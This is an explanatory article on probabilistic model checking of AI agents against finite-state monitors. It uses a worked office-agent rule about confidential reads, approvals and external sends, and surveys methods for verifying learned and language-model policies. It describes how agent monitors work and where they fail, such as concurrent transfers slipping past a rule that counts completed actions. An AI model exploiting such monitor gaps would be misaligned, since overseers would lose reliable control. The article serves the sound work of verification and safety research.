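# Probabilistic model checking with finite-state monitors, and what it can certify about a learned policy

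## Agents, traces and finite-state monitors

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do a particular thing, such as lose a message. An analyst supplies a mathematical model of the system and an exact description of the behaviour, and a program calculates the probability. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the chance that an airbag fails to deploy as an example, and name networked systems, communication protocols and randomised algorithms as applications. Engineers can usually write down models of these systems because they designed them.

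AI agents can be analysed in the same way. An agent takes a series of actions to complete a task. In many current agents, a large language model chooses these actions, which may include reading mailboxes, moving money or editing shared documents. A company that runs such an agent might want to know how likely the agent is to leak a confidential record. Specifying the leak exactly is fairly easy, but modelling the agent is hard because its behaviour comes from training and nobody has a list of its probabilities.

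### The office agent and its monitor

As an example, an office agent does one of five things at each step: it does ordinary work, reads a confidential record, asks a human for approval and gets it, sends something outside the company, or finishes. If the human refuses, the step counts as ordinary work. The agent's one rule is that after reading a confidential record, it must not send anything outside the company unless it has received approval since that read.

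A *label* is a symbol from a finite set that represents what happened at a step. The labels here are "work", "confidential read", "approval", "external send" and "finish". A *trace* is the sequence of labels recorded while the agent runs, one for each step. It omits everything else about the run, including what happened inside the language model. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors with a similar restriction. They check recorded messages, tool calls and tool results against rules, and neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

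A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states, in which the current state and the label being read determine the next state. A *monitor* is such an automaton that reads an agent's trace and reports any breach of a rule. The monitor for the office rule needs three states: "clear" when no confidential read is waiting for approval, "pending" when one is, and "violation" once the agent has broken the rule. It never leaves "violation". It starts in "clear" and moves as follows.

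| Present state | work | confidential read | approval | external send | finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | pending | clear | clear | clear |
| pending | pending | pending | clear | violation | pending |
| violation | violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

Suppose the agent produces the trace work, confidential read, approval, external send, finish. The monitor's states after these steps are clear, pending, clear, clear and clear, so it reports no violation. If the approval comes before the read instead, the trace is work, approval, confidential read, external send, finish, and the states are clear, clear, pending, violation and violation. The send breaks the rule because an approval given before the read does not cover it.

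Both traces contain the same five labels, so a guard that inspected each call on its own would have to treat the two sends alike. In practice, the constraints that teams want on agents tend to concern sequences, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Examples include requiring approval before acting and forbidding contact with outside parties once the agent has touched confidential data. The office rule combines these two constraints.

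The office monitor also has a precedent in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider drew a two-state automaton for a policy that forbids any send after a file read. In his automaton, one read rules out sending for the rest of the run. The office monitor allows sending again after approval, and it adds an explicit state for a breach.

Deployed rules can look much the same. An example in *Authoring temporal policies*, which documents Amazon Web Services' Dogwood language, permits a transfer of funds only if a balance lookup has completed within the previous five minutes and no lookup of the transaction history has completed since. After a history lookup, transfers are denied until a new balance lookup completes. Unlike the office monitor, this rule also denies transfers at the start, before any balance lookup. It needs a clock, which a finite automaton lacks,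 but adding a label for each clock tick can solve this.

The three-state monitor cannot track which records a human has approved. If the agent reads two records and a human approves the release of one, the monitor returns to "clear" even though the other has not been approved. A stricter monitor could track which records still await approval, but it would need a state for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of *n* records, plus the violation state. Ten records would already require 1,025 states. If the number of records has no limit, no finite automaton can track them all. For rules that tie an approval to a particular object, Kekatos and colleagues therefore use a richer logic that can refer to the data in each call.

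In *Automata-based properties*, Parker (2011) calls a rule like the office rule a regular safety property. Every trace that breaks such a rule has a *bad prefix*, a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the rule, and a finite automaton can recognise all the bad prefixes. In the second trace above, the bad prefix is work, approval, confidential read, external send. Because the automaton is deterministic, each trace takes it through exactly one sequence of states, so two people who run the monitor on the same trace will get the same result.

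### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities belong to the agent and its surroundings, not to the monitor. The standard way to represent them is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The probability of a path through the chain is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

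Parker uses a chain with four states as a teaching example. The system always moves from the starting state to a state labelled "try". From there it reaches a final state with probability 0.98, fails with probability 0.01, and stays where it is with probability 0.01. After a failure it goes back to the start. The path from the start through one try to a failure has probability 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. Neither the starting state nor the final state has a label, so an analyst who can see labels but not states cannot tell from an empty label alone whether the system has yet to begin or has already finished.

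For an agent, some of the probabilities come from the environment, such as whether a human gives approval or a search returns a confidential record, and the rest come from the agent's choices. A *Markov decision process* models only the environment. It gives the probabilities of the next state for each action available in a state, but doesn't specify which action the agent will take. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *learned policy* is one produced by training, such as a neural network or a language model agent.

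Once the policy is fixed, no open choices remain, and the decision process turns into a Markov chain. If the policy looks only at the present state, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to *s′*. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, work through a small case. From position A, the action "up" leads to position B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. Their policy picks "up" at A with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks "down", which never leads to B. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

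When a policy has memory, the current state of the environment may not be enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which an agent can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. The policy takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on its first attempt and always takes the safe one after that. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38, and each later attempt with probability 0.3, although the environment is in the same state each time.

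The fix is to include the policy's memory in the state. Here one extra bit is enough, to record whether the first attempt has happened. A policy with finite memory always yields a finite chain this way. If the memory is unbounded, the whole history becomes the state and the chain has infinitely many states. Real agents are close to this case. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a language model agent as choosing its actions based on the interaction history, and it is unclear whether the resulting traces behave like those of any finite chain small enough to use.

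### Four states of knowledge

How much an analyst can compute depends on how much of the chain they know. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual levels of knowledge in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, and the four cases below adapt them to agents.

When the **environment and policy are both known**, which the literature calls the white-box setting, the analyst has every transition probability or can compute it from the formula above. For the office agent, the analyst would need the agent's action probabilities in every situation and a model of the whole office, down to the chance that a given request is approved.

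In the **grey-box setting**, the analyst knows the office agent's states and every possible move between them, but not the probabilities of those moves. The analyst can estimate the probabilities from data. In an example from Kueffner and colleagues, someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, sees 400 heads, and concludes that the chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Such a conclusion is a *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct"), which means that an estimate is within a stated error of the truth with at least a stated confidence.

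In the black-box setting, the analyst can identify each state as the system enters it, but cannot tell whether there are more states or moves still to be seen. Researchers commonly assume a known lower limit on the probability of any possible move. For example, if a coin can be tossed without limit, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none. Without a known lower limit on a nonzero chance of heads, the analyst cannot distinguish these two cases from any finite run of tails.

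An ordinary log of the office agent shows the analyst only labels. The analyst sees "confidential read" but not which of many underlying situations produced it. If those situations form a Markov chain, this is a *hidden Markov model*, in which the analyst can observe labels that depend on the states but not the states themselves. Kueffner and colleagues state that neither their method nor the others they review applies when the state is hidden.

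Methods also differ in how the analyst must gather data. Some require starting the system in any state the analyst chooses, some require only restarting it from the beginning, and others work with a fixed set of existing records. A team with a test copy of the office agent can restart it at will, while an outside auditor may have only the records.

### Three kinds of claim

People who say that a monitor makes an agent safe may mean quite different things by it.

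They may be making a claim about future runs as a group, such as "the chance of a violation within 200 steps is at most 1%." The *violation probability* is the probability that a run drives the monitor into its violation state within a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. When the chain is known, model checking computes this probability by combining the chain and the monitor into a larger *product chain*, whose states are pairs of a chain state and a monitor state. A probability of 1% would mean that about ten runs in a thousand contain a violation, but it would not identify which ones.

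*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) describes the traditional scheme for giving a verdict on the present run. The monitor returns "false" if every continuation of the trace so far breaks the rule, "true" if every continuation obeys it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On the office rule, the monitor can return "false" as soon as it enters its violation state. It cannot return "true" while the agent is still running, because the agent could always read another record and send it out. It can return "true" only after the label "finish", and only if nothing can follow that label. If the rule were instead that every request eventually gets an answer, with no deadline, no finite part of an endless run would be enough for a verdict of "true" or "false".

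Finally, a monitor can prevent a violation only if it checks each step before the step takes effect. The monitors in Schneider's theory do this, halting a system that is about to break a policy. A monitor that reads finished logs, as in the study by Kekatos and colleagues, can only detect violations. Even on a live system, prevention can depend on when a step enters the trace. InfoQ relays an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers leaves out those in progress and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

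The word "certified" can refer to more than one of these claims. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for agents, uses it both for enforcement on each stream of actions, taking the tests that classify those actions as given, and for a bound on risk under explicit probabilistic assumptions. Here, certifying a claim means showing that it holds, or that it holds with a stated confidence, under explicit assumptions. The question is then which of the three claims one can certify in each of the four states of knowledge.

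Gross and Spieker model the environment, query the trained policy for its action probabilities and check the resulting Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same method to language models. Wang and Wei learn a chain from recorded traces and use it to predict violations while the agent runs. Kueffner and colleagues use samples to estimate a range for each unknown probability, then compute bounds that hold for every model within those ranges. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) surveys methods that sample whole runs to decide whether a property holds with at least a given probability. Other methods monitor each run as it happens and block any step that would break a rule, without estimating probabilities. Agent-C does this for language model agents' tool calls in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025).

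## The exact calculation when the Markov chain is known

Suppose the office agent follows a Markov chain with five states, one for each label: work, read, approval, send and finish. The state is what the agent did at its latest step. After work, the agent works again with probability 0.5, reads a confidential record with probability 0.2, sends something outside the company with probability 0.2, and finishes with probability 0.1. After a read, it gets approval with probability 0.3, sends with probability 0.1, and returns to work with probability 0.6. An approval or a send always leads back to work, and an agent that has finished stays finished. These numbers are made up for illustration.

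To calculate the probability that a run breaks the office rule, we have to track the chain's state and the monitor's state together. A send straight after work breaks the rule if a confidential read is still waiting for approval, and is harmless otherwise. The chain is in the state "work" in both cases, and only the monitor's state shows whether a read is waiting.

### The product chain

The product chain does this. Write (s, q) for the pair of chain state *s* and monitor state *q*, P(s, s′) for the chain's probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, L(s) for the label of *s*, and δ(q, ℓ) for the state that the monitor enters from *q* when it reads the label ℓ. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, defines the product's probabilities as follows:

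P′((s, q), (s′, q′)) = P(s, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The chain makes its random move as before, then the monitor reads the label of the new state and moves accordingly. The monitor also reads the label of the first state, so a run of the office agent that begins with work starts in the pair (work, clear).

Five chain states and three monitor states make fifteen pairs, but three of them never occur. The pair (read, clear) is one of these, because the monitor is never in "clear" just after a confidential read. These are the moves from the pairs in which the agent is still running and has not broken the rule:

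| Pair | Next pair and its probability |
|---|---|
| (work, clear) | (work, clear) 0.5; (read, pending) 0.2; (send, clear) 0.2; (finish, clear) 0.1 |
| (work, pending) | (work, pending) 0.5; (read, pending) 0.2; (send, violation) 0.2; (finish, pending) 0.1 |
| (read, pending) | (approval, clear) 0.3; (send, violation) 0.1; (work, pending) 0.6 |
| (approval, clear) | (work, clear) 1 |
| (send, clear) | (work, clear) 1 |

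### Why the product gives the right probability

The violation probability equals the probability that the product chain reaches a *violation pair*, meaning a pair whose monitor state is "violation". The proof relies on the monitor being deterministic.

The labels on any path through the original chain lead the monitor through exactly one sequence of states, so each path corresponds to exactly one path of pairs. Deleting the monitor states from a path of pairs gives back the original path, so the correspondence is one to one. Matching paths have the same probability, because each move between pairs has the same probability as the chain move inside it. For example, the path work, read, send has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and so does the path (work, clear), (read, pending), (send, violation). A path breaks the rule exactly when the monitor enters "violation", which is exactly when the matching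 path of pairs reaches a violation pair. The probability of breaking the rule therefore equals the probability of reaching a violation pair.

Runs can be arbitrarily long, so Katoen cuts each violating path off at its first violation. None of the shortened paths is the beginning of another, so no run is counted twice, and the violation probability is the sum of the shortened paths' probabilities. For the office agent, the shortest such path contributes 0.02. Two paths have one more move: work, work, read, send contributes 0.01, and work, read, work, send contributes 0.024. The chance of a violation within three moves of the start is therefore 0.054. The full sum also includes infinitely many longer paths.

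Sometimes the sum has finitely many terms. In an example from Katoen's lectures, the chain simulates a die by tossing a fair coin. The automaton accepts runs that start with tails, end in a 1 or a 3, and include at most five tails. Only four paths qualify, with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, which add up to 5/16.

The reduction also works in the other direction. To find the probability that a chain ever reaches a set of target states, an analyst can label those states "target" and all others "other", and use an automaton with two states, "not yet" and "reached". The automaton moves to "reached" when it reads "target" and stays there. The probability that it accepts is the probability that the chain reaches the target set. A program that can either check a chain against a deterministic finite automaton or compute the probability of reaching a set of states can therefore do both.

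### The office agent's risk

To sum the infinite series, let *x* be the probability of an eventual violation from (work, clear), *y* the same probability from (work, pending), and *r* the same probability from (read, pending). A pair's risk is the average of the risks of the pairs that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Violation pairs have risk 1. The two finish pairs without a violation have risk 0, because a finished agent does nothing more. The pairs (approval, clear) and (send, clear) have risk *x*, because both lead straight to (work, clear). The table then gives three equations:

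x = 0.5x + 0.2r + 0.2x

y = 0.5y + 0.2r + 0.2

r = 0.3x + 0.1 + 0.6y

The first simplifies to x = 2r/3 and the second to y = 0.4r + 0.4. Putting both into the third gives r = 0.44r + 0.34, so r = 17/28. It follows that

x = 17/42 ≈ 0.405 and y = 9/14 ≈ 0.643.

An agent that starts in the state "work" with a clean record breaks the rule in about four runs out of ten. If it is in "work" with a read still pending, it breaks the rule in more than six out of ten. A display that showed only the agent's current activity would look the same in both cases, so it could not show the agent's risk.

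These figures are for runs with no time limit. To calculate the probability of a violation within *k* moves, the analyst starts with a risk of 1 for violation pairs and 0 for all others, then does *k* rounds of updates, each replacing every pair's risk with the weighted average of the risks one move later. From (work, clear), the probability is about 0.264 for ten moves and 0.372 for twenty. At 200 moves it agrees with 17/42 to at least nine decimal places, because almost every run has finished by then.

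When the chain is known, the analyst can also calculate the effect of a change before making it. Suppose the agent could no longer return to work after a read, and instead got approval with probability 0.9 or sent without it with probability 0.1. The third equation becomes r = 0.9x + 0.1, and the violation probability from a clean start falls from 17/42 to 1/6. The chance of an unapproved send straight after a read is 0.1 in both versions, so most of the original risk came from reads that the agent left pending while it did other things.

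For the two-state automaton, whose target is any external send, approved or not, similar equations give a probability of 11/16, or about 0.688. A guard that treated every send as a breach would therefore flag 69% of runs, although only 40% break the rule.

### What the chain and the monitor must supply

The chain must have finitely many states, so that there are finitely many equations, and the analyst must know its transition probabilities. If the analyst knows only a range for each probability, the answer is also a range. Each state must also have exactly one label. If a state produces one of several labels at random with known probabilities, the analyst can split it into one state for each label.

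A violation has probability zero exactly when no sequence of possible moves leads from the starting pair to a violation pair. As Katoen notes, searching the product's graph is enough to decide whether a rule holds with probability one, without solving any equations. An analyst in the grey-box setting, who knows every possible move but not the probabilities, can therefore still certify that a violation is impossible. The office agent fails this test because a read can lead directly to a send. An agent that passed would have to act differently while a read is pending, and its chain would need two separate work states to describe this.

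The monitor must have exactly one next state for each label it reads in a given state. If it had none, some probability would be lost from the product. Katoen stresses that the product is still a Markov chain because the monitor is deterministic.

### Double counting in nondeterministic automata

In a *nondeterministic finite automaton*, a label can lead to several next states. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on it ends in an accepting state. Rules often take this form when people write them as patterns, such as "somewhere in the trace there is a confidential read, and later a send, with no approval in between".

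An automaton for that pattern can have three states: "waiting", "armed" and "violation". It starts in "waiting" and can stay there on any label, but on a confidential read it can also move to "armed". From "armed", a send moves it to "violation", an approval ends that run of the automaton, and any other label keeps it in "armed". It never leaves "violation". This automaton accepts exactly the traces that break the office rule.

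However, a nondeterministic monitor can accept one trace in several ways. Consider the path work, read, work, read, send, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0024. One accepting run moves to "armed" at the first read, and another moves there at the second. If an analyst builds a product by the earlier formula, with a move for every permitted next state, the path is counted once for each run and contributes 0.0048 instead of 0.0024.

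The errors add up. For the office agent, the equations of this faulty product give 17/19, or about 0.895, but the true answer is 0.405. If the chance of finishing after work falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the chance of more work rises to 0.55, the equations give exactly 2, which cannot be a probability.

The faulty product computes the average number of accepting runs. In this example, that is the average number of confidential reads in an agent run that the agent follows with a send before getting approval. The agent makes two confidential reads per run on average, and each has a 17/38 chance of ending this way, so the average is 17/19. *A No-go Theorem for Coalgebraic Product Construction* (Kori and Watanabe, 2025) studies this count as a problem of its own and shows how to compute it in polynomial time. In the paper's example, a user of a server can reach an undesirable state in several ways,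 and the expected count is 3.

The usual remedy is *determinisation*, which replaces the automaton with a deterministic one that tracks the set of states the original could be in. For the pattern above, this adds no states. The set containing only "waiting" corresponds to "clear", the set of "waiting" and "armed" corresponds to "pending", and all sets that include "violation" can be merged into one state. The result is the three-state office monitor.

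In other cases the number of states grows exponentially, because making an automaton with *n* states deterministic can produce a state for each of its 2ⁿ sets of states. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the agent makes an external send exactly ten steps before it finishes. A nondeterministic automaton needs twelve states: one for waiting, ten for counting from a send, and one for acceptance. A deterministic automaton needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the agent could finish at any step and the current state must therefore record which of the last ten steps were sends.

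The twelve-state automaton, however, has at most one accepting run on any trace, because the agent finishes only once and at most one send can come exactly ten steps earlier. Such an automaton is called *unambiguous*. Its average number of accepting runs equals the probability of acceptance, since each accepted trace has one accepting run and every other trace has none. The probabilities of the moves out of a pair may still add up to more than 1, so the product need not be a Markov chain, but the linear equations give the right answer without determinisation.

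### What the no-go theorem rules out

According to Kori and Watanabe, it was an open question whether any product construction could handle every nondeterministic automaton directly. They prove that no construction in one broad class can do so.

In this class, which Watanabe, Junges, Rot and Hasuo had defined earlier, a fixed rule builds the product by combining one step of the chain with one step of the automaton into weighted moves between pairs of states. The rule must not depend on what the states are called, and merging states before applying it must give the same result as merging them afterwards. If the rule also satisfies an equation in the framework called the *correctness criterion*, the answer is guaranteed to be right for every chain and every automaton.

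The theorem is that no recipe for Markov chains and nondeterministic finite automata satisfies this criterion when the desired answer is the probability of an accepted trace, even if the recipe may return any non-negative weights, not only probabilities.

To see why, suppose the automaton can move to any of three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. The recipe receives only the set of these states, with nothing to distinguish one from another, so it must give each the same weight *w*. Now merge *a* and *b* into a single state *d*. Weights add when states merge, so *d* has weight 2*w* and *c* still has weight *w*. But the automaton's options are now the set of *d* and *c*, and the recipe must give these equal weight too. Hence 2*w* = *w*, so *w* is zero. The same argument covers sets of other sizes. If all such weights are zero, the product can never get past its first step, so it misses every longer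 trace that the automaton should accept.

The difficulty is that probabilities add up, but a set does not record how many times it contains something. Counting the automaton's runs removes this difficulty, and Kori and Watanabe's method for counting automata does satisfy the criterion. Unambiguous automata are a special case of counting automata.

The theorem's criterion is sufficient for a correct product but not necessary, so a recipe could in principle fail it and still give correct answers. The theorem does not rule out determinising first, because that changes the automaton before the product is built. It also covers only finite traces and sets no lower bound on computation time. These limits don't affect the office monitor, which is deterministic from the start, but they matter to people who write rules as patterns or formulas and have software translate them into automata.

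### Runs that never end

The office agent always finishes eventually, but many deployed agents run indefinitely. Suppose the agent never finishes, and the probability of finishing is added to that of working again, which becomes 0.6. The equations then give x = y = r = 1, so the agent eventually breaks the rule with probability 1. The first violation comes after 17.5 moves on average. For an agent like this, a violation probability is informative only over a finite horizon.

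Other rules make sense only for endless runs. "Every confidential read eventually gets an approval" has no bad prefix, so an automaton cannot check it by reaching a violation state. A *Büchi automaton* accepts an endless trace if it has a run that visits some accepting state infinitely often. If the automaton is deterministic, the product is the same as before, but the analyst needs to know which pairs recur infinitely often.

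The calculation for a finite chain uses its *bottom strongly connected components*. Such a component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no move leaves. With probability 1, a run enters one of these components and then visits every state in it infinitely often. Katoen therefore finds these components in the product, picks out those that contain an accepting pair, and computes the probability of reaching one of them, which again only requires solving linear equations.

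In the never-ending office agent, the states work, read, approval and send form a single component, so approvals recur forever with probability 1. With probability 1, then, the agent keeps the rule that every confidential read is eventually followed by an approval. It also breaks the office rule with probability 1, because an approval that comes after the send satisfies the eventual-approval rule but not the office rule.

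Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some rules of this kind, such as "from some point on, the agent only works". *Rabin automata* can, because their acceptance condition also lists states that must stop recurring. Büchi automata are also harder to determinise. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (Hahn, Li and colleagues, 2015) explains that tracking sets of states is enough to determinise automata on finite traces but not Büchi automata. Its method starts with simple constructions and refines them only for components they leave undecided.

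### What the calculation costs

With a deterministic monitor, the number of equations is at most the number of chain states times the number of monitor states, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time. A three-state monitor therefore at most triples the number of equations needed for the chain alone. Complicated rules and very large chains add more computation.

Early research dealt with how long the calculation takes when the rule is complicated. Researchers usually wrote such rules in *linear temporal logic*, a language with operators such as "next" and "until". A short formula can require a very large automaton. In 1985 Moshe Vardi gave a general method whose running time was triply exponential in the length of the formula, along with a shortcut that would have removed one of the exponentials. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, reports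 that he later found an error in the shortcut.

In 1995, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis reduced the running time to a single exponential in the length of the formula. Their method modifies the chain step by step, simplifying the formula each time, until only a statement about single states remains. This avoids building an automaton for the whole formula. Deciding whether the formula holds with probability 1 takes time linear in the size of the chain, and computing the exact probability takes polynomial time. They consider this a good tradeoff because programs tend to be large and specifications short. They also proved that the worst case is doubly exponential if some choices remain open, as in a Markov decision process, so fixing the agent's policy before checking it makes the hardest cases much easier.

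Later researchers looked for automata that require less computation. In 2003 Couvreur, Saheb and Sutre gave a polynomial-time algorithm for Büchi automata in which no two states accept a common trace, and by 2023 another group had extended this approach to all unambiguous Büchi automata. *Accelerating Markov Chain Model Checking*, by Li, Paul and colleagues, then gave a way to shrink such automata further by resolving some of their choices at random. In 2025 they tested it with a 20-state Markov chain on a family of automata designed to show the benefit. For one member of the family, the automaton shrank from 127 states to 9 and the total time fell from about 1,202 seconds to 0.58. The next member was too large for the older method.

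The gain on more ordinary rules is harder to judge. Li and colleagues reduced an automaton for one rule about a communication protocol from 6,147 states to 16. But an earlier version of the software that generated the automaton had produced one with 16 states directly, so here their method made up for a poor translation.

Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata*, handle endless runs differently, describing a rule by a family of small automata that read finite traces. Each family has a leading automaton and others that check the stretches a run could repeat forever. Such families can be exponentially smaller than a single deterministic automaton, and the paper gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for checking Markov chains against them. The algorithm still works if the automata that check repetition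 are only unambiguous, as long as the leading one is deterministic. The results are theoretical, and the paper reports no experimental running times.

For agents with simple rules, the size of the chain is likely to matter more than the size of the automaton. Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, shrink the chain before building the product. If two labels in a row leave the monitor in the same state as a single label would, one move can replace two. In the office agent, an approval followed by work has the same effect on the monitor as an approval alone, so a move from read to work labelled "approval" can replace the approval state. The send state can be removed in the same way. This leaves three of the five states, and the eventual violation probability is still 17/42. But a horizon can no longer be counted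 in moves, because some moves now stand for two steps.

Matsumoto and colleagues compared their tool with Storm, a widely used model checker. On a model of a fault-tolerant circuit, shortcutting reduced the chain from 18.8 million states to 7.9 million and the total time from about 1,055 seconds to 494. The same workflow took 1,065 seconds without shortcutting, so the whole gain came from shortcutting.

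Shortcutting does not explain their headline 18-fold speedup, which comes from a model of a contract-signing protocol where the time fell from 6.74 seconds to 0.37. With shortcutting switched off, the tool took 0.34 seconds, so the speedup must have come from other parts of the workflow, such as building the product beforehand and passing fewer labels to Storm. Shortcutting can even make things worse. In a model of leader election, it removed 17 states but raised the number of moves in the product from 5,268 to 132,103, and the total time rose from 0.27 seconds with Storm alone to 0.44.

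Most of these running times are for close approximations, not exact fractions like 17/42. Matsumoto and colleagues used Storm's exact mode only for their smallest model, which has 101 states. For the others, they aimed for lower and upper bounds on the probability that differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

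## Checking a learned policy when its environment is modelled

The exact calculation needs a Markov chain, which can come from any source. Engineers who have a model of the environment can build the chain by querying the trained policy. They give the neural network each state the agent can reach and read off its action probabilities, which doesn't require understanding its weights. Together with the environment model, these probabilities supply every number in the formula for P(s, s′). The engineers then form the product of the chain and the monitor and solve a set of linear equations.

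Two networks that give the same action probabilities in every reachable state produce the same chain, whatever their training data, rewards or design. This is an advantage over methods that analyse a network's inner workings. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that proving properties of common networks that way is NP-hard, so the work can grow exponentially with the network's size. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also break assumptions that many of these methods rely on. Querying avoids both problems because it treats the network as a lookup table.

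### Querying the policy in every reachable state

Gross and Spieker published a method of this kind in 2024 for policies that choose actions at random. Their program starts in the environment's first state, queries the policy for its action probabilities, and adds every state that a possible action could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left, then passes the resulting chain to Storm. To include a monitor, the program can build the product during this search. If the policy's input does not include the monitor's state, the program still needs only one query per environment state.

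*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* replaces the network with a language model. The program describes each state in a prompt, and the model outputs the name of an action. The first three rows below come from Gross and Spieker, and the others come from the tests on language models.

| Policy | Event checked | States | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
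| Trained network | Crossing a road safely (Freeway) | 496 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| Trained network | Hitting a falling object (Crazy Climber) | 40,960 | 0 | 1,313 s |
| Trained network | Collision within 100 steps (Avoidance) | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Falling through ice (Frozen Lake) | 17 | 0.97 | 13 s |
| Mistral (7B) | Falling through ice (Frozen Lake) | 4 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | Falling through ice (Frozen Lake) | 17 | 0.98 | 15,276 s |
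| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Bankruptcy (Stock Market) | 691 | 0.15 | 678 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | Bankruptcy (Stock Market) | – | – | stopped after 5 hours |

The Crazy Climber result shows why the policy has to be part of the calculation. When Gross and Spieker checked the environment alone, they could conclude only that the probability of a collision was at most 1, but when they included the trained policy, the probability was 0.

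Building the chain took nearly all the time in their tests, and each query is far slower when the policy is a language model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake. The language models tested were small open models that generally played badly, but a more capable model would not necessarily be faster to query.

Mistral gets a perfect score on Frozen Lake but never reaches the goal, which is at least six moves from the start, because it can reach only four positions. A policy that always answered "up" would slide along the top row and produce the same chain. An analyst who checks a safety rule should therefore also check that the agent completes its task.

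The language model tests also depend on a fixed random seed, so the same prompt always gets the same reply. The results are exact only for this seeded version, because the software did not expose the model's next-word probabilities and the program could not build a chain for an agent that samples a fresh reply each time.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) is the most recent test of the method, and it used no training. Language models wrote every weight of a small neural network directly, and Storm then checked the networks in environments with up to 16,496 states. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, the first network written achieved the best possible probability of completing its task.

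In another experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. A three-state monitor can express this rule. One network satisfied it with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then revised the weights using a list of the network's mistakes. This raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the rule fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, that probability returned to 1.

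The share of good decisions is a poor guide to the violation probability, which also depends on where the bad decisions occur. A single bad decision can cause a violation in every run if every run passes through that state, but bad decisions in states that the agent never visits have no effect.

Gross also took six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. All six completed the first two jobs with probability 1. Four also completed the third with probability 1, but the other two completed it with probability 0. The first check could not have revealed this difference, because its model ended after the second job.

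### Grouping states that are too many to list

A car's speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can query a driving policy in every state. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead divide the states into regions. Their program calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action across each region. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the region and recalculates them. This gives a finite model with a range for each transition probability, and the worst case within those ranges is an upper bound on the true violation probability.

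The bound can be far too high. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing, Bacci and Parker obtained a bound of 0.63 over 20 steps with rectangular regions and 0 with octagonal ones. Both bounds are valid for the same policy, so the 0.63 came from how the program grouped states, not from the policy's behaviour. To save time, the program had also merged regions that lay inside ones already visited. Without this merging, rectangles gave a bound of 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

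On a cruise control task with a seven-step horizon, the bounds ranged from 0.62 to 0.031, depending on the settings. Computing the lowest took 152 minutes and 16,899 abstract states. For a pendulum over six steps, the bound was 0.057 after about 70 minutes, and attempts at finer detail reached the three-hour limit. These were typically the longest horizons that Bacci and Parker could check in that time, using networks with two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each.

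Dividing the whole state space finely is wasteful if only a few places need the detail. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, add detail only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Their program starts with one yes-or-no condition, whether a state is unsafe, and merges all states with the same answer. It allows a move between two merged states if the policy could make that move from at least one real state inside the first. It then computes the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state. Merging can only overstate the risk, so if this figure is within the chosen limit, the policy is safe.

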